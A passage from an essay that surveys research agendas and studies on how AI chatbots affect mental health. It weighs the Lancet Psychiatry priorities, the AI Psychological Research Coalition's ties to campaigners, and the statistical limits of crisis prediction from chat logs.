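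*Multidisciplinary research priorities for artificial intelligence in mental health* (Linardon, Firth and colleagues, 2026, *Lancet Psychiatry*) sets four priorities for AI in mental health care: safety and evidence; ethics, equity and patients' views; the role of clinicians; and putting the technology into practice. The paper calls for trials that compare treatments, which could help settle whether a therapy chatbot works better than existing care. We would learn less from them about teenagers who talk to a companion chatbot every night and never see a clinician.

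The AI Psychological Research Coalition focuses on everyday use. It agreed on its agenda at a conference at UNC on 19 and 20 October 2026, which it announced in *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). SmarterArticles lists the seven areas:

- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- thinking and learning
- relationships and attachment
- emotions and identity
- overreliance and dependency
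- knowledge and information
- human development, especially in children and adolescents

The coalition also plans shared research facilities and a literature review that it will keep up to date. Its seven areas are topics to study, so researchers would still have to design the studies, including choosing comparison groups and sample sizes.

The coalition has close ties to campaign groups. Fairplay (2026), which campaigns to protect children from technology companies, announced in February that it was joining the launch, along with the Center for Humane Technology, the Human Change Foundation and Prinstein's university. The coalition was then called the AI Psychological *Harms* Research Coalition. Chatterjee (2026), in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, reports that lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended the October conference alongside psychologists. According to SmarterArticles,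 the coalition presents its literature review as a way to connect researchers with campaigners.

These ties could bias the research, because people who already believe that chatbots are harmful may look less hard for benefits. But the ties don't make the research wrong, and campaigners may hear about harms before academics do. The coalition's researchers could reduce the risk of bias by registering their outcomes, including possible benefits, before collecting data and by publishing every result. Research that companies pay for needs the same safeguards.

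The agendas also share contributors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Prinstein helped set up the coalition, and the Dutch psychologist Claudi Bockting took part in the January workshop and co-wrote the *Lancet Psychiatry* paper.

Prinstein (2025) told the Senate that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act". Acting early is reasonable for easy precautions with few side effects, but it is harder to defend for a measure that could cut lonely people off from something that helps them, unless someone also checks what happens to those people.

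### Studies already under way

The UCSF and Stanford project, one of the first of its kind, will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. López González reports that Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists involved, hopes to find patterns that could predict a crisis, which companies might use to restrict access or alert a child's parents.

To tell whether a pattern predicts a crisis, researchers also need to know how often it appears in people who stay well. If one user in 10,000 is about to have a crisis, and the pattern appears in 80% of those users and 1% of everyone else, fewer than 1% of the users who show it are about to have a crisis.

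Stanford's SPIRALS project, which produced the study of 19 users' logs, is still collecting accounts from people who have had a harmful experience with a chatbot. Sharing transcripts is optional. The AI Psychological Research Coalition is also collecting anonymous stories. Its questionnaire takes 10 to 15 minutes and is open only to adults, so it will not fill the gap in evidence on children. Both projects may uncover kinds of harm that researchers haven't thought to measure, but neither can show how common those harms are.

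The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing* describes a three-year, $3.6 million study of how developers might design AI, including chatbots, for long-term wellbeing as well as short-term satisfaction. Karina Vold, Ashton Anderson and Louis Tay lead the project, which is based at the University of Toronto and Purdue University. Its results could be useful for trials of product features, since a design that people like after a week may not leave them better off after a year.

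None of these projects appears to be following a large group of children starting before they use chatbots heavily, or linking chat logs to a national registry.
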